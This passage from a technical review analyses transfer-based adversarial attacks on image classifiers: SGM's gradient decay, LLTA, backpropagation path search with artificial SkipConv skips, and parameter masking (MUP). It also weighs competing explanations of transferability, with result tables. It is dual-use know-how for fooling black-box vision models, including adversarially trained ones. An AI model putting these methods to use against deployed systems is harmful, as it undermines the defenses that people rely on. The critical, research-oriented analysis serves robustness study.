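In SGM the attacker chooses one γ for the whole surrogate. An attacker could instead give each residual branch its own decay factor, which changes the gradient to

∂ℓ/∂z_L · (1 + γ_L J_L) ··· (1 + γ₁J₁) · ∂z₀/∂x

A path's weight is then the product of the factors of the branches it passes through. A single γ gives all paths of the same length the same weight, but with separate factors, a path through branches 3 and 7 has weight γ₃γ₇, which may be larger than the weight of a path through branches 40 and 41. The attacker still can't choose each path's weight freely, because 50 factors determine the weights of all 2⁵⁰ paths in ResNet-152. Since no factor exceeds 1, the path through branches 3 and 7 can never have a larger weight than the path through branch 3 alone.

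Fang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Learn Transferable Attack*, used 12 such factors for ResNet-50. They tuned the factors to make the gradient at the image small, on the theory that a more nearly linear loss gives more transferable directions. This required no second model. Their attack, LLTA, repeats this tuning at every step, adds random numbers between −0.5 and 0.5 to the factors, and combines the gradients from many draws. It also uses diverse inputs.

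LLTA's average transfer success rate was 57.95 per cent without any change to the backward pass. It rose to 83.39 per cent with one factor for the whole network, 84.83 per cent with four factors and 86.56 per cent with one factor per branch. Most of the improvement therefore came from adding the first factor.

The random numbers mattered more than the number of factors. When Fang and colleagues used the tuned factors without the random numbers, the rate fell to 71.07 per cent, below the 79.46 per cent of SGM combined with diverse inputs. Their tuning criterion may partly explain the drop. Shrinking the factors usually shrinks the gradient, so the criterion tends to select the very small values at which SGM fails.

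In *Backpropagation Path Search On Adversarial Transferability*, Xu, Gu and colleagues (2023) chose the weights by testing them on another model. Their method, backpropagation path search (PAS), also creates new paths through layers that have no skip connection.

### An artificial skip for a convolution

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of learned weights, the kernel, over its input. SkipConv, the new component in PAS, splits the kernel k into a fixed skip kernel I and a remainder k − I. Convolution is linear in the kernel, so the outputs of the two parts add up to the original output. In the backward pass, SkipConv multiplies the gradient through the remainder by γ and leaves the gradient through I unchanged.

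For a 3×3 kernel with one input and one output channel, I has a 1 in the centre and zeros elsewhere:

| Kernel | Top row | Middle row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, k | 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 | 0, −0.4, 0 | −0.2, −0.4, −0.2 |
| Skip, I | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Remainder, k − I | 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 | 0, −1.4, 0 | −0.2, −0.4, −0.2 |
| Backward pass at γ = 0.5 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 | 0, 0.3, 0 | −0.1, −0.2, −0.1 |

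Suppose the layer's input at some position has the rows (1, 2, 1), (3, 5, 3) and (1, 1, 1). The original kernel outputs −1.6. The skip kernel outputs 5 and the remainder outputs −6.6, which still sum to −1.6. But the gradient now passes back through I + 0.5(k − I), the last row of the table. The eight outer weights are half their original size, and the centre weight has changed from −0.4 to 0.3, so the gradient through the centre changes sign.

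The backward kernel equals γk + (1 − γ)I, the same kind of weighted average as SGM's factor for a residual block. But a residual branch learned its parameters with the skip connection in place, whereas this layer learned k without one. The remainder, k − I, therefore contains a −I that fully cancels the skip when γ is 1. When γ is smaller, part of the skip remains, and the attack follows a gradient path that doesn't exist in the trained network.

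Real layers have many channels. Xu and colleagues put a 1 at the centre of the skip kernel for every pair of input and output channels, so each output channel receives the sum of all the input channels. This kernel is no longer an identity, but it works even when a layer changes the number of channels, which a true identity can't do. In the backward pass, every input channel receives the same value through the skip, the sum of the gradients from all output channels, so the artificial skip preserves a gradient's position but not its channel.

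The artificial skip can also be strong. At γ = 0.9, SkipConv adds about 0.1 to every centre weight in the backward pass, while the learned weights of a 256-channel layer are usually a few hundredths or less.

Adding artificial skips increases the number of paths through ResNet-152 from 10¹⁵ to about 5 × 10⁴⁷. With these skips, the three convolutions in a branch give eight routes through it, and the real skip connection makes nine per block across fifty blocks.

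### The search

PAS assigns separate weights to the residual branches and the convolutions, about 200 for ResNet-152. It also changes the gradient through ReLUs, an idea from *Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2020). Together these links form the search space, a graph of all the paths the gradient can take during backpropagation.

To score a set of weights, Xu and colleagues make one-step adversarial examples from 256 pictures and count how many fool a validation model, normally VGG19. They use one step because it takes little compute and, in their tests, still separated better weights from worse ones. But the score is rough. By their significance test, with 200 pictures they can reliably distinguish two sets of weights only if the success rates differ by about 10 percentage points.

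PAS can't test every combination of weights, so it uses Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of the scores so far and uses it to choose the next weights to test. Hyperband reduces the computation used on unpromising candidates. After 2,000 trials, PAS keeps the best set of weights and uses it for every picture.

Xu and colleagues estimate that the search takes about 20 times as much computation as a ten-step attack on 1,000 pictures. Running all 2,000 trials in full with 256 pictures would take 512,000 backward passes, about 51 times as many as that attack, so Hyperband presumably stops many trials early. An attacker runs the search only once per surrogate, so for 5,000 pictures it takes only about four times as much computation as the attack itself.

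### Comparison with SGM

Xu and colleagues made adversarial examples on ResNet-152 from 5,000 pictures. The transfer success rates, in per cent, included:

| Attack | SENet-154 | Inception-v3 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | ViT-B/16 | Adversarially trained Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain iterated attack | 26.3 | 23.5 | 18.7 | 5.1 | 12.2 |
| Same, with VGG19 as a second surrogate | 38.6 | 27.6 | 24.1 | 6.2 | 13.2 |
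| SGM | 61.9 | 53.2 | 43.3 | 11.7 | 31.6 |
| IAA | 82.5 | 76.3 | 58.3 | – | 43.3 |
| PAS | 85.0 | 83.8 | 77.2 | 50.3 | 59.3 |

IAA, from *Rethinking Adversarial Transferability from a Data Distribution Perspective*, already used Bayesian optimisation to set the strength of the residual branches and the shape of a smooth replacement for ReLU. PAS clearly beats IAA on the harder targets, but with DenseNet-201 as the surrogate, its lead on ordinary targets is only 1 to 7 points. In the second row, the attacker has the same two models as in PAS but uses VGG19 as a surrogate instead of using it to evaluate the search, which makes this row a useful control.

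A weakness of the comparison is that Xu and colleagues took results for some attacks from other papers instead of rerunning the attacks, and their figure for SGM on Inception-v3 is 4 points lower than Wang and colleagues reported in their earlier study of SGM.

Such differences can matter a great deal. IAA, for example, beats SGM by 23 points on Inception-v3 in the table, but by only 9 points in the 2026 benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Over all 13 models in that benchmark, IAA averages 48.1 per cent and SGM 46.5. LLTA averages 68.7 per cent but needs at least 50 gradients per step, while SGM needs one. The benchmark does not include PAS.

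Xu and colleagues also ran the search with parts of PAS removed. These are the average success rates, in per cent, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate:

| Weights | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 33.3 | 20.3 |
| Searched, residual branches only | 57.4 | 23.8 |
| Searched, convolutions only | 76.2 | 38.3 |
| Searched, all links | 90.4 | 66.6 |

The second row is SGM with a searched factor for each branch. The ordinary SGM results that Xu and colleagues quote average 25.8 per cent on the same three adversarially trained targets, so searching for separate factors brought no visible benefit over one fixed γ. The gain came from the artificial skips, which on their own gave better transfer than weighting ResNet-50's real skip connections.

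#### The weights it found

The search gave the final layers much smaller weights than the rest. This agrees with the ResNet-18 experiment that led to SGM, in which skipping the last two residual branches improved transfer. The weights in the middle of the network were irregular, though the search avoided runs of neighbouring layers with very small weights. Xu and colleagues interpret this as selective retention of useful gradients. But a weight that hardly affects the score could take almost any value, and repeated searches would be needed to distinguish selective retention from this kind of arbitrary variation.

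They also present heat maps in which the modified gradients concentrate on the object more than on the background. These maps describe the direction of the attack. They don't show that the surrogate itself relies more on the object, because its forward pass and therefore its classification are unchanged.

Recent work applies similar ideas to vision transformers, mostly with preset weights. *TESSER* (2025) assigns one factor to each type of layer and cuts off the gradient through attention beyond a certain depth, because deeper attention layers tend to contain patterns specific to one model. It sets the factors and the cut-off from sensitivity tests. Among the attacks that Wang, Ge and colleagues review, Virtual Dense Connection adds artificial links between transformer blocks for the backward pass only, much as SkipConv does for convolutions. LL2S uses online learning to adjust several alterations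 of the transformer during the attack. It averaged 75.6 per cent, the highest among the transformer-specific attacks in the benchmark.

### Discarding parameters instead of paths

Masking Unimportant Parameters (MUP) selects what to discard by a different rule. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Better Transferability via Masking Unimportant Parameters*, start from the fact that engineers can often delete many of a network's parameters with little loss of accuracy. They suspect that adversarial examples overfit these redundant parameters. For each parameter θᵢ they compute

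Vᵢ = |θᵢ · ∂ℓ/∂θᵢ|

This approximates how much the loss would change if θᵢ were zero. At each step MUP scores all the parameters for the current picture, sets the lowest-scoring ones to zero and computes the attack's gradient with the remaining parameters. This takes two backward passes per step instead of one.

Wang and colleagues describe MUP as masking parameters during backpropagation, but Yang and colleagues' algorithm also uses the masked parameters in the forward pass. MUP therefore changes both the surrogate's features and its derivatives, as erosion does.

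SGM and MUP differ in which gradients they treat as specific to the surrogate. SGM weakens every residual branch, however important its parameters are for the image. MUP removes low-scoring parameters wherever they are, regardless of path length.

Yang and colleagues masked 25 per cent of the parameters in a DenseNet-121 surrogate. This raised the average success rate over nine targets from 48.6 to 59.9 per cent with momentum, and from 85.7 to 88.6 per cent with TAIG-R, a stronger attack that averages gradients over many altered copies of the image. Scoring parameters by their absolute size alone brought no improvement, so the gain depends on which parameters are masked.

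*RaPA* (2025) casts doubt on the explanation. In its tests with targeted attacks on ResNet-50, removing the most important 0.5 per cent of parameters cut the success rate by more than 46 per cent, while removing the least important 0.5 per cent barely changed it. Adversarial examples seem to depend too heavily on a few important parameters, which MUP keeps. The test is not decisive, because MUP removes a far larger share of parameters, and a network without its most important parameters may classify badly.

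In the 2026 benchmark, MUP and SGM were practically tied, at 46.6 and 46.5 per cent. MUP did 7 points better on Inception-v3, while SGM did nearly 5 points better on MobileNet-v2, a small network for mobile devices. The two methods therefore probably don't discard the same information.

### Shared paths or a fit to the validation model

A search with 2,000 trials can find weights that suit only the validation model, or even only the 256 pictures used for validation. A success rate near 50 per cent on 256 pictures has a sampling error of about 3 points. If all the candidates were equally good and their errors independent, the best of 2,000 would score about 11 points above the average by luck. Testing the chosen weights on other pictures and models removes this advantage from the final results, but it doesn't make the individual weights any more meaningful.

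Xu and colleagues repeated the search with other validation models, keeping ResNet-50 as the surrogate:

| Validation model | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, the surrogate itself | 87.8 | 60.5 |
| VGG19 | 90.4 | 66.6 |
| Inception-v3 | 91.1 | 63.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 93.1 | 67.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 94.0 | 72.5 |

The choice changes the results by up to 6 points on ordinary targets and 12 on the others. But a fit to a second model cannot be the main source of the gain, because the search in the first row used no second model. The result for ViT-B/16 supports the same conclusion. PAS fooled it more than four times as often as SGM did, although a vision transformer has little in common with VGG19.

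PAS can evaluate path weights on the surrogate itself because it scores them with one-step attacks, which fail there often enough that better weights can still improve the score. A set of weights scores well if its attack direction still raises the loss after one long step. The search may therefore select directions that remain harmful far from the original image, and these could transfer better even if they follow no particular shared path.

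The success of the artificial skips also complicates the case for shared paths. The kernel in these skips contains only ones and zeros, so a route through them carries less of what the surrogate has learned. They could improve transfer by diluting surrogate-specific gradients, even if the surrogate's own skip connections carried nothing especially transferable.

Comparing the weights would be more informative than comparing success rates. If searches with VGG19 and DenseNet-121 as validation models gave ResNet-50 similar weights, this would suggest that certain layers carry more transferable gradients. An attacker could also apply the weights found for one ResNet-50 to a separately trained copy. If they worked equally well, they would reflect the architecture rather than the first network's parameters.

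## Why gradients along short paths might be shared between models

SGM improves transfer by shifting the gradient towards short paths, but its success rates don't show why this helps. Short paths may carry low-level features that most networks learn, or they may contain less computation specific to the surrogate. Alternatively, long paths may give an unreliable gradient, which would be a problem on the surrogate too.

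### Low-level features

Wu and colleagues believe that skip connections expose extra low-level information, which different networks share. Their argument has three premises:

1. Separately trained networks are more alike in their early layers, which detect edges and textures, than in their late layers.
2. Skip connections preserve these early features as the network deepens.
3. A gradient that returns through skip connections therefore carries more low-level information than one that returns through residual branches.

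The conclusion is that a perturbation made from this gradient disturbs features that the target also uses.

The first premise has good support. Researchers usually test it by showing two networks the same images and comparing how a layer in each represents them, for example with centered kernel alignment (CKA). *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment*, a 2025 survey, reports that early convolutional layers behave similarly across networks and settle early in training. *Vision CNNs trained to estimate spatial latents learned similar ventral-stream-aligned representations* (2024) provides a stricter test because its networks learned different tasks, such as estimating an object's distance or naming its category. Their early and middle layers remained similar, while their late layers diverged. In the earlier layers, networks trained on different spatial tasks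 often differed no more than networks trained on the same task from different random initializations.

Factors other than depth also affect how much models share. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) describes a rough correspondence between networks at every depth, including between their late layers. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) finds that very large networks contain a block of layers that all have nearly the same representation, which is unique to each network. Layers outside the block are often similar across architectures. *Convergent Learning* (2015) finds that networks learn only some features reliably.

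The second premise is weaker. A skip connection passes its input on, but each block adds to that input, and later blocks can cancel what earlier ones added. According to *The Platonic Defense* (2026), Mahaut and Baroni found that image classifiers discard low-level image statistics more strongly in their later layers, so some low-level features evidently do not survive to the end.

The third premise has a more basic problem. The derivative of an unchanged skip connection is 1 whatever features it carries, so preserving a feature on the way forward does not put information about it into the gradient on the way back. The gradient on the path of length 0 starts at the classifier. If W is the classifier's weight matrix, p the list of class probabilities and y a list with a 1 for the correct class and zeros elsewhere, the gradient arriving at each of the 49 positions in ResNet-152's final feature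 map is

(p − y)W / 49

The loss gradient at the output of the last residual block shows which channels to raise or lower to make the correct class less likely. It is the most class-specific signal in the network, and the skip connections copy it back to earlier layers. It reaches low-level features only at the end, in the stem, which the gradient along every other path also passes through.

The copying might be justified if successive blocks refine the same features, as the iterative-estimation view of residual networks holds. A channel would then have roughly the same meaning in early and late blocks, so shifting its first estimate would also shift the final one. But the shared information would then be a rough estimate of high-level features, which is not the explanation Wu and colleagues give.

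The low-level account also predicts that the position of a branch matters. Early branches compute the shared features, so an attacker should leave them at full weight and weaken only the late ones. Two results fit this prediction. Skipping the last two branches improved transfer in the ResNet-18 experiment, and backpropagation path search gave small weights to final layers. But SGM weakens the first branch as much as the last and still works well. Xu and colleagues also searched for separate factors for ResNet-50's residual branches and saw no visible benefit over one fixed γ on adversarially trained targets. If the early branches carried most of the shared gradient, the search should have done better, because it could have left them at full weight.

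### Less computation specific to the surrogate

Wang and colleagues state a simpler principle in their extended study, that the gradient from shorter paths should dominate. One can reconstruct the reasoning behind it as follows:

1. Every learned layer contains some peculiarities of the network it belongs to.
2. The gradient along a path is a product of the derivatives of the layers it passes through, so these peculiarities compound.
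3. Short paths pass through fewer learned layers.

The gradient along short paths should therefore agree better with other networks' gradients.

Differences between two networks can compound quickly along a path, as a simple model shows. Suppose that the branches of the two networks correspond one to one, and that each branch's derivative is a single number. A share s of the derivative's average squared size comes from a part common to both networks, and the rest comes from an independent part. The correlation between the two networks' gradients along a path of length k is then sᵏ. Even with s at 0.8, the correlation is 0.51 for a path of length 3, 0.11 for length 10 and only 0.004 for length 25.

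If depth adds peculiarities, shallow networks should also make better surrogates than deep ones. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, tested this before SGM existed. (The first author is Lei Wu, not the Dongxian Wu who led the work on SGM.) They trained plain networks on handwritten digits, with 500 units in each hidden layer, and attacked them with FGSM at an ε of 40. The transfer success rates, in per cent, were:

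| Hidden layers in the surrogate | Target with 0 | Target with 2 | Target with 4 | Target with 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 62.9 | 62.9 | 64.4 |
| 2 | 52.9 | – | 48.3 | 49.4 |
| 4 | 47.3 | 43.1 | – | 44.8 |
| 8 | 31.2 | 29.2 | 29.0 | – |

In every column, transfer falls as the surrogate gets deeper, and it hardly depends on the target's depth. The paper reports test accuracies above 98 per cent for all its digit networks, but a network without hidden layers is a linear classifier and normally reaches only about 92 per cent. The surrogate whose adversarial examples transferred best was therefore probably the least accurate one.

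The pattern is less regular among residual networks. On CIFAR-10, Lei Wu and colleagues found that one-step examples fooled a DenseNet 71.6 per cent of the time when made on ResNet-20, 65.8 per cent on ResNet-44 and 40.3 per cent on ResNet-56. Against ResNet-20, however, examples from ResNet-56 did slightly better than those from ResNet-44. On ImageNet, five-step examples from ResNet-18 fooled VGG13 more often than those from ResNet-101 (58.0 per cent against 41.6) but fooled DenseNet-161 less often (35.8 against 43.2). In their 2020 study of SGM, Dongxian Wu and colleagues also found that the ranking of surrogates depends on the target, and they suspect that similarity between the surrogate's and the target's architectures is responsible.

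VGG networks are harder for this account to explain, because their gradients pass through few layers and can still transfer badly. VGG13's whole gradient passes through 13 learned layers, while the average path in ResNet-101 passes through about 20, by the earlier estimate of how gradients shrink. VGG13's five-step examples fooled DenseNet-121 only 15.9 per cent of the time, compared with 46.9 per cent for ResNet-101's.

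SGM's results don't follow path length closely either. At γ = 0.5, the same estimate gives a mean path length of about 1 branch in ResNet-18 and 6 in ResNet-152. Yet SGM on ResNet-18 had the lowest success rate on Inception-v3 of the eight surrogates in the 2020 study, so shorter paths don't always transfer better. The gain from SGM also doesn't grow steadily with depth, since ResNet-34, with 16 blocks, gained slightly more than ResNet-152, with 50.

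A short path in a deep network is not a shallow network, as the earlier objections to the ensemble view of Veit and colleagues show. Its derivatives depend on features that the whole network computed, and a deep network may compute better features. Defenders of this account can cite this difference, but it also makes experiments on shallow surrogates only indirect evidence about short paths in deep networks.

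### More reliable gradients

The remaining explanation starts with the gradient of a single network. Its premises are that a gradient that has passed through many nonlinear layers changes erratically from one input to the next, that this variation does not transfer, and that decay removes it by weakening long paths. If they hold, the resulting direction should work better over a long step on any network, including the surrogate.

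In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied this variation in very simple untrained networks. Each network took one number, returned one number, and had 200 ReLUs in every hidden layer. They computed each network's derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the derivative changed like a random walk, so nearby inputs had similar derivatives. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, in which successive values are uncorrelated. The derivative of a 50-layer residual network fell between these two patterns.

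Assume that half the ReLUs in each layer are active for a given input, and a quarter are active for both of two inputs. A path contributes to the gradient only if all its ReLUs are active, so each additional layer halves the fraction of one input's active paths that are also active for the other. Because the paths' random weights are uncorrelated, the two gradients in a plain network of L layers have a correlation of 1/2ᴸ.

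In a residual block, the skip connection contributes 1 to both the variance of the gradient and the covariance between the two inputs. The branch contributes 1 to the variance but only 1/2 to the covariance. Without batch normalisation, which rescales the values in each layer, L blocks give

correlation = (1 + 1/2)ᴸ / (1 + 1)ᴸ = (3/4)ᴸ

Expanding the numerator by path length shows that the part of the gradient that passes through k branches has a correlation of 1/2ᵏ between the two inputs. The correlation therefore falls with path length, from 1 for k = 0 to 1/8 for k = 3 and about 1/1000 for k = 10.

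The same calculation applies to SGM. Decay multiplies each branch's contribution by γ², since variances and covariances are products of two gradients, and the correlation becomes

( (1 + γ²/2) / (1 + γ²) )ᴸ

This has the same form as a result that Balduzzi and colleagues derive for highway networks, which are related to residual networks. For 50 blocks, the correlation is less than one in a million at γ = 1, about 0.005 at γ = 0.5 and 0.38 at γ = 0.2. Decay at the strength that works best on ResNets would thus turn an almost random gradient into a fairly stable one.

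Real networks begin with less noise than this, because batch normalisation slows the loss of correlation. Balduzzi and colleagues analyse a network that multiplies its branches by a constant β in both the forward and backward passes. At 100 layers, they predict a correlation of 0.1 when β is 1 and 0.7 when β is 0.1. On CIFAR-10 images, they confirm that gradients lose their structure much faster with depth in convolutional networks without skip connections.

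This theory describes networks before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect the problem to shrink as a network learns. It also compares two inputs to one network, whereas transfer involves one input to two networks. Linking erratic gradients to poor transfer therefore requires further evidence.

Lei Wu and colleagues provided that link in the 2018 study. They added random noise with a standard deviation of 15 pixel units to many copies of a picture and averaged a model's gradients over the copies. The average had a higher cosine similarity with the target model's gradient than the ordinary gradient did, and the similarity rose with the number of copies. This held on 5,000 pictures for two pairs of models, VGG13 with VGG16 as the target and DenseNet-121 with VGG13 as the target. For one picture, they also separated ResNet-34's gradient into the averaged direction and the remainder.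 A small change along either one fooled ResNet-34, but DenseNet-121's label did not change even after a large change along the remainder.

Averaging also raised success rates considerably. When both attacks used 100 gradient computations per picture, examples from ResNet-152 fooled DenseNet-121 in 52.5 per cent of cases without averaging and 81.3 per cent with it. Against VGG19, the rate rose from 42.9 to 72.6 per cent. Noise in the surrogate's gradient is therefore a major obstacle to transfer, though these experiments do not show that the noise comes from long paths.

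#### Success on the surrogate itself

If SGM only removed what was peculiar to the surrogate, it should fool the surrogate less often. With a single step it does the opposite. At ε = 16, Wu and colleagues measured these success rates, in per cent:

| Surrogate | FGSM on the surrogate | One-step SGM on the surrogate | Gain on the surrogate | Gain on the six other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 71.53 | 76.90 | 5.4 | 1.2 to 6.2 |
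| DenseNet-201 | 81.51 | 87.73 | 6.2 | 5.8 to 8.7 |

One-step SGM improves the attack on the surrogate about as much as on other models. A more reliable gradient would explain both gains without assuming that only the short paths share certain directions with other networks. By contrast, translation invariance raised the success rate on Inception-v3 from 25.7 to 33.6 per cent in a one-step attack from ResNet-152, but lowered the rate on the surrogate from 71.5 to 49.3 per cent.

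Other details fit the reliability account. FGSM's success on its own surrogate fell as ε rose from 4 to 16, which suggests that the gradient at the original image was unreliable at that distance. SGM's advantage was largest in the same range. One-step attacks were also less successful on deeper surrogates, which should have noisier gradients according to the theory.

The ten-step results are harder to explain this way. Each step is only 2 units long, about the size at which SGM's one-step advantage on the surrogate begins, yet the gains on other models are several times the one-step gains. Noise could still matter if it makes successive steps cancel, as the size of PGD's perturbations suggests. The success rate on the surrogate can't show whether this happens, because it is close to 100 per cent with or without SGM.

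In the extended study, adding SGM raised GRA's success rate on SENet-154 by 12.3 points and the momentum attack's by 11.6. GRA already averages gradients, so SGM should have added little to it if removing noise were SGM's only benefit. Either GRA leaves much of the noise in place, or SGM also does something else.

*Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples* tries to reduce the noise in a different way. Its backward pass ignores which values the ReLUs blocked in the forward pass. This removes the switching that produces shattered gradients in the theory, but keeps the long paths. In a residual network, it also makes the gradient through the branches too large relative to that through the skip connections, so the method rescales the branches to correct this. The method improves transfer, and adding SGM improves it further, so the two methods do not remove exactly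 the same thing.

### Broader patterns at smaller γ

Wang and colleagues looked for a visible change in what the gradient emphasises. They used SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of a picture, much as Lei Wu and colleagues did, and displays the result as a map. On four pictures (a hammerhead shark, toilet tissue, an espresso and a Granny Smith apple), two ResNets and two DenseNets produced clearly different maps. For DenseNet-121, the highlighted area then grew as γ fell from 1.0 to 0.5. Wang and colleagues conclude that decay moves the perturbation from local patterns towards more global features that transfer better. (The caption says that they decayed the gradient from the skip connections, but SGM decays the gradient from the residual branches.)

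They then made adversarial versions of the four pictures on DenseNet-121 and measured the confidence of ResNet-50 in the correct class. The averages over five runs, in per cent, were:

| γ | Picture (a) | Picture (b) | Picture (c) | Picture (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 16.84 | 19.71 | 0.48 | 41.35 |
| 0.9 | 15.94 | 21.92 | 0.18 | 13.09 |
| 0.8 | 3.62 | 10.79 | 0.04 | 11.46 |
| 0.7 | 1.93 | 5.86 | 0.02 | 0.40 |
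| 0.6 | 0.98 | 5.50 | 0.01 | 0.003 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 5.50 | 0.0002 | 0.00006 |

Confidence falls overall for all four pictures, though for picture (b) it first rises slightly at γ = 0.9. Picture (c) adds little, because ResNet-50 had almost no confidence in the correct class even without decay. Five runs reduce the effect of the attack's random starting point, but the sample is still only four pictures. Wang and colleagues also chose pictures that the networks classified with high confidence, so the results may not hold for ordinary ones. The success rates on thousands of pictures are far better evidence that decay helps, but only the maps provide new evidence about why.

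That evidence is ambiguous because the broader patterns could come from the architecture alone. DenseNet-121 averages over all positions before its classifier and halves its resolution by averaging neighbouring positions. During backpropagation, each of these steps spreads the gradient evenly across the positions it averaged, so gradients along the shortest paths reach the whole image regardless of its content. Giving these paths more weight would broaden the patterns even if the paths carried no features that another network uses.

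The maps also fit poorly with the original account. Edges and textures are local patterns, but the extended study attributes better transfer to global ones. SmoothGrad already averages out some of the gradient noise, so the remaining change with γ suggests that decay does more than remove noise. It may only redistribute the gradient across the image.

### Measuring agreement by path length

Transfer success rates depend on both the similarity between two models' gradients and the smoothness of the models. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) derives a lower bound on transfer in which these are separate factors. The explanations based on low-level features and on shallow computation concern similarity, while the noise explanation concerns smoothness, so distinguishing between them would require measuring both properties for each path length.

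The surrogate's gradient can be split exactly by path length, by applying the same block-by-block shortcut backwards from the loss. Each part, gₖ, is the gradient with respect to the input image from all paths of length k. Finding g₀ to g₁₅ takes about as much computation as 15 ordinary backward passes. SGM's gradient at any γ is the sum of γᵏgₖ over all lengths.

An experimenter would compute the cosine similarity between each gₖ and the target's ordinary gradient for the same picture. Random directions in a 224 by 224 pixel colour picture have a typical cosine of only about 0.003, so averages over thousands of pictures would reveal even slight agreement. The next step would be to compare paths of equal length through early and late branches, and then repeat everything with gradients averaged over noisy copies. The explanations predict different results:

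| Measurement | Low-level features | Shallower computation | More reliable gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer paths | Agreement falls mainly when the added branches are late ones | Agreement falls wherever the branches are | Agreement falls wherever the branches are |
| Paths through one branch | Early branches agree better than late ones | Little difference | Little difference |
| Longer paths, after averaging over noisy copies | The fall remains | The fall remains | Most of the fall disappears |

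In ResNet-152, the gradient along the path of length 0 reaches only about a tenth of the pixels, so this path needs separate treatment. If the target model's gradient were spread evenly over the image, the cosine similarity between the two gradients could not exceed about 0.32, even if they agreed perfectly on those pixels. Comparing the gradients only where both are nonzero would avoid this limit, as would using a DenseNet.

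A limited literature search found no study that had made this measurement, though one may exist. Mądry and colleagues compared the angles between whole gradients of different networks, and Lei Wu and colleagues later did the same with averaged gradients. Neither group separated the paths. Veit and colleagues separated them by length, but they measured only the size of the gradient, and only in one network.

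## Two formal accounts: perturbation interactions and data distribution

Unlike the informal explanations based on low-level features, path depth and gradient noise, two formal accounts of transferability each define a single number that can be compared with an attack's success rate. One measures how much the changes to different pixels depend on each other, and the other measures whether an attack moves a picture away from other pictures of its class.

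### How changed pixels interact

Suppose an attack changes two pixels, A and B. Let v(S) be the effect on the surrogate when the attacker changes only the pixels in the set S:

| Pixels changed | None | A | B | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect, v | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

The separate effects add up to 3, but the joint effect is 5, so the interaction between A and B is 5 − 1 − 2 = 2. If the joint effect were 2.5, the interaction would be −0.5, and the two changes would partly work against each other.

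In a real picture, the interaction between A and B also depends on which other pixels have changed. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, average over all the possibilities:

I(A, B) = average over S of [ v(S ∪ {A, B}) − v(S ∪ {A}) − v(S ∪ {B}) + v(S) ]

S is a set of pixels other than A and B. Each size of S has the same total weight, split equally among the sets of that size. If C is the only other pixel, and the interaction between A and B is 2 when C is unchanged and 0 when C is changed, then I(A, B) is the average, 1.

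These weights come from the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a reward among players. A player's Shapley value is the average amount that player adds to the reward, over all orders in which the players could join. I(A, B) is the Shapley value of A and B acting as one player, minus the sum of A's value in a game without B and B's value in a game without A.

The number of sets doubles with every additional pixel, but the average interaction over all pairs is much cheaper to compute. For n pixels it equals

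1/(n − 1) · average over i of [ v(all) − v(all except i) − v(i) + v(none) ]

In practice, the attacker divides the picture into a 16 by 16 grid and treats each cell as one pixel. Computing the exact average then takes 514 forward passes per picture.

### The link to transfer

Wang, Ren and colleagues claim that perturbations with lower interactions transfer better, and they count SGM among the methods that lower interactions. They tested the first claim on two ResNets and two DenseNets, using each network's perturbations to attack the two networks of the other kind. They varied how the attack penalised large changes, but stopped every attack at the same overall perturbation size. Across these settings, they found a negative correlation between the average interaction on the surrogate and the average effect on the target. SGM was not one of the settings, so the correlation does not directly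 show that SGM works by lowering interactions.

The theory starts from a comparison between one large step and many small ones. Zhang and colleagues approximate the loss near the picture by a quadratic function. If H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss and δ is the perturbation, the interactions add up to

total interaction = δᵀHδ

This total counts each pair of pixels twice and includes each pixel's interaction with itself. Total interaction is therefore the curvature of the loss along the perturbation, multiplied by the perturbation's squared length. A perturbation has low interaction if the loss rises along it in a nearly straight line.

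An attack that takes many small steps moves further in directions where the loss curves upwards, because the gradient grows as the attack moves along them. Suppose the step sizes add up to 2. A single step multiplies the initial gradient by 2 in every direction. Many tiny steps also multiply it by 2 where the curvature is zero, but by e² − 1, or about 6.4, where the curvature is 1. The iterated attack therefore has higher interaction, even after the attacker scales both perturbations to the same length.

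Both papers combine this result with the finding that iterated attacks transfer worse than one-step attacks. But that finding does not hold for every surrogate. With ResNet-152, ten-step PGD fooled DenseNet-201 more often than FGSM did. If the theorem applies in this case, the attack with higher interaction transferred better.

### The derivation for erosion and SGM

The argument that Zhang and colleagues give for skip connection erosion has five steps:

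1. Random multipliers on the skip connections act roughly like noise added to the surrogate's output.
2. Lei Wu and colleagues' method of averaging gradients over noisy pictures is also equivalent to adding noise to the output.
3. On average, such noise raises class probabilities below 0.5 and lowers those above 0.5.
4. The surrogate's probabilities for the wrong classes therefore become more balanced.
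5. When these probabilities are more balanced, a one-step attack of the same strength has lower interaction.

Step 4 does not follow from step 3. If the probabilities changed from 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01 to 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, both wrong classes would become more probable, but the gap between them would double. Zhang and colleagues assume the greater balance separately.

For SGM, they compare weakening the gradient through residual branches to dropping part of it, and they cite their earlier result that dropout reduces interactions. The comparison is reasonable for the average gradient, but ordinary dropout also changes the forward pass and SGM does not, so the dropout result may not hold for SGM.

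Four assumptions apply to all twelve methods in the paper:

- The loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class.
- A quadratic approximation of the loss is accurate enough.
- The perturbation does not greatly change which values the ReLUs block.
- The sign function and the limit on each pixel's change make no essential difference between attacks.

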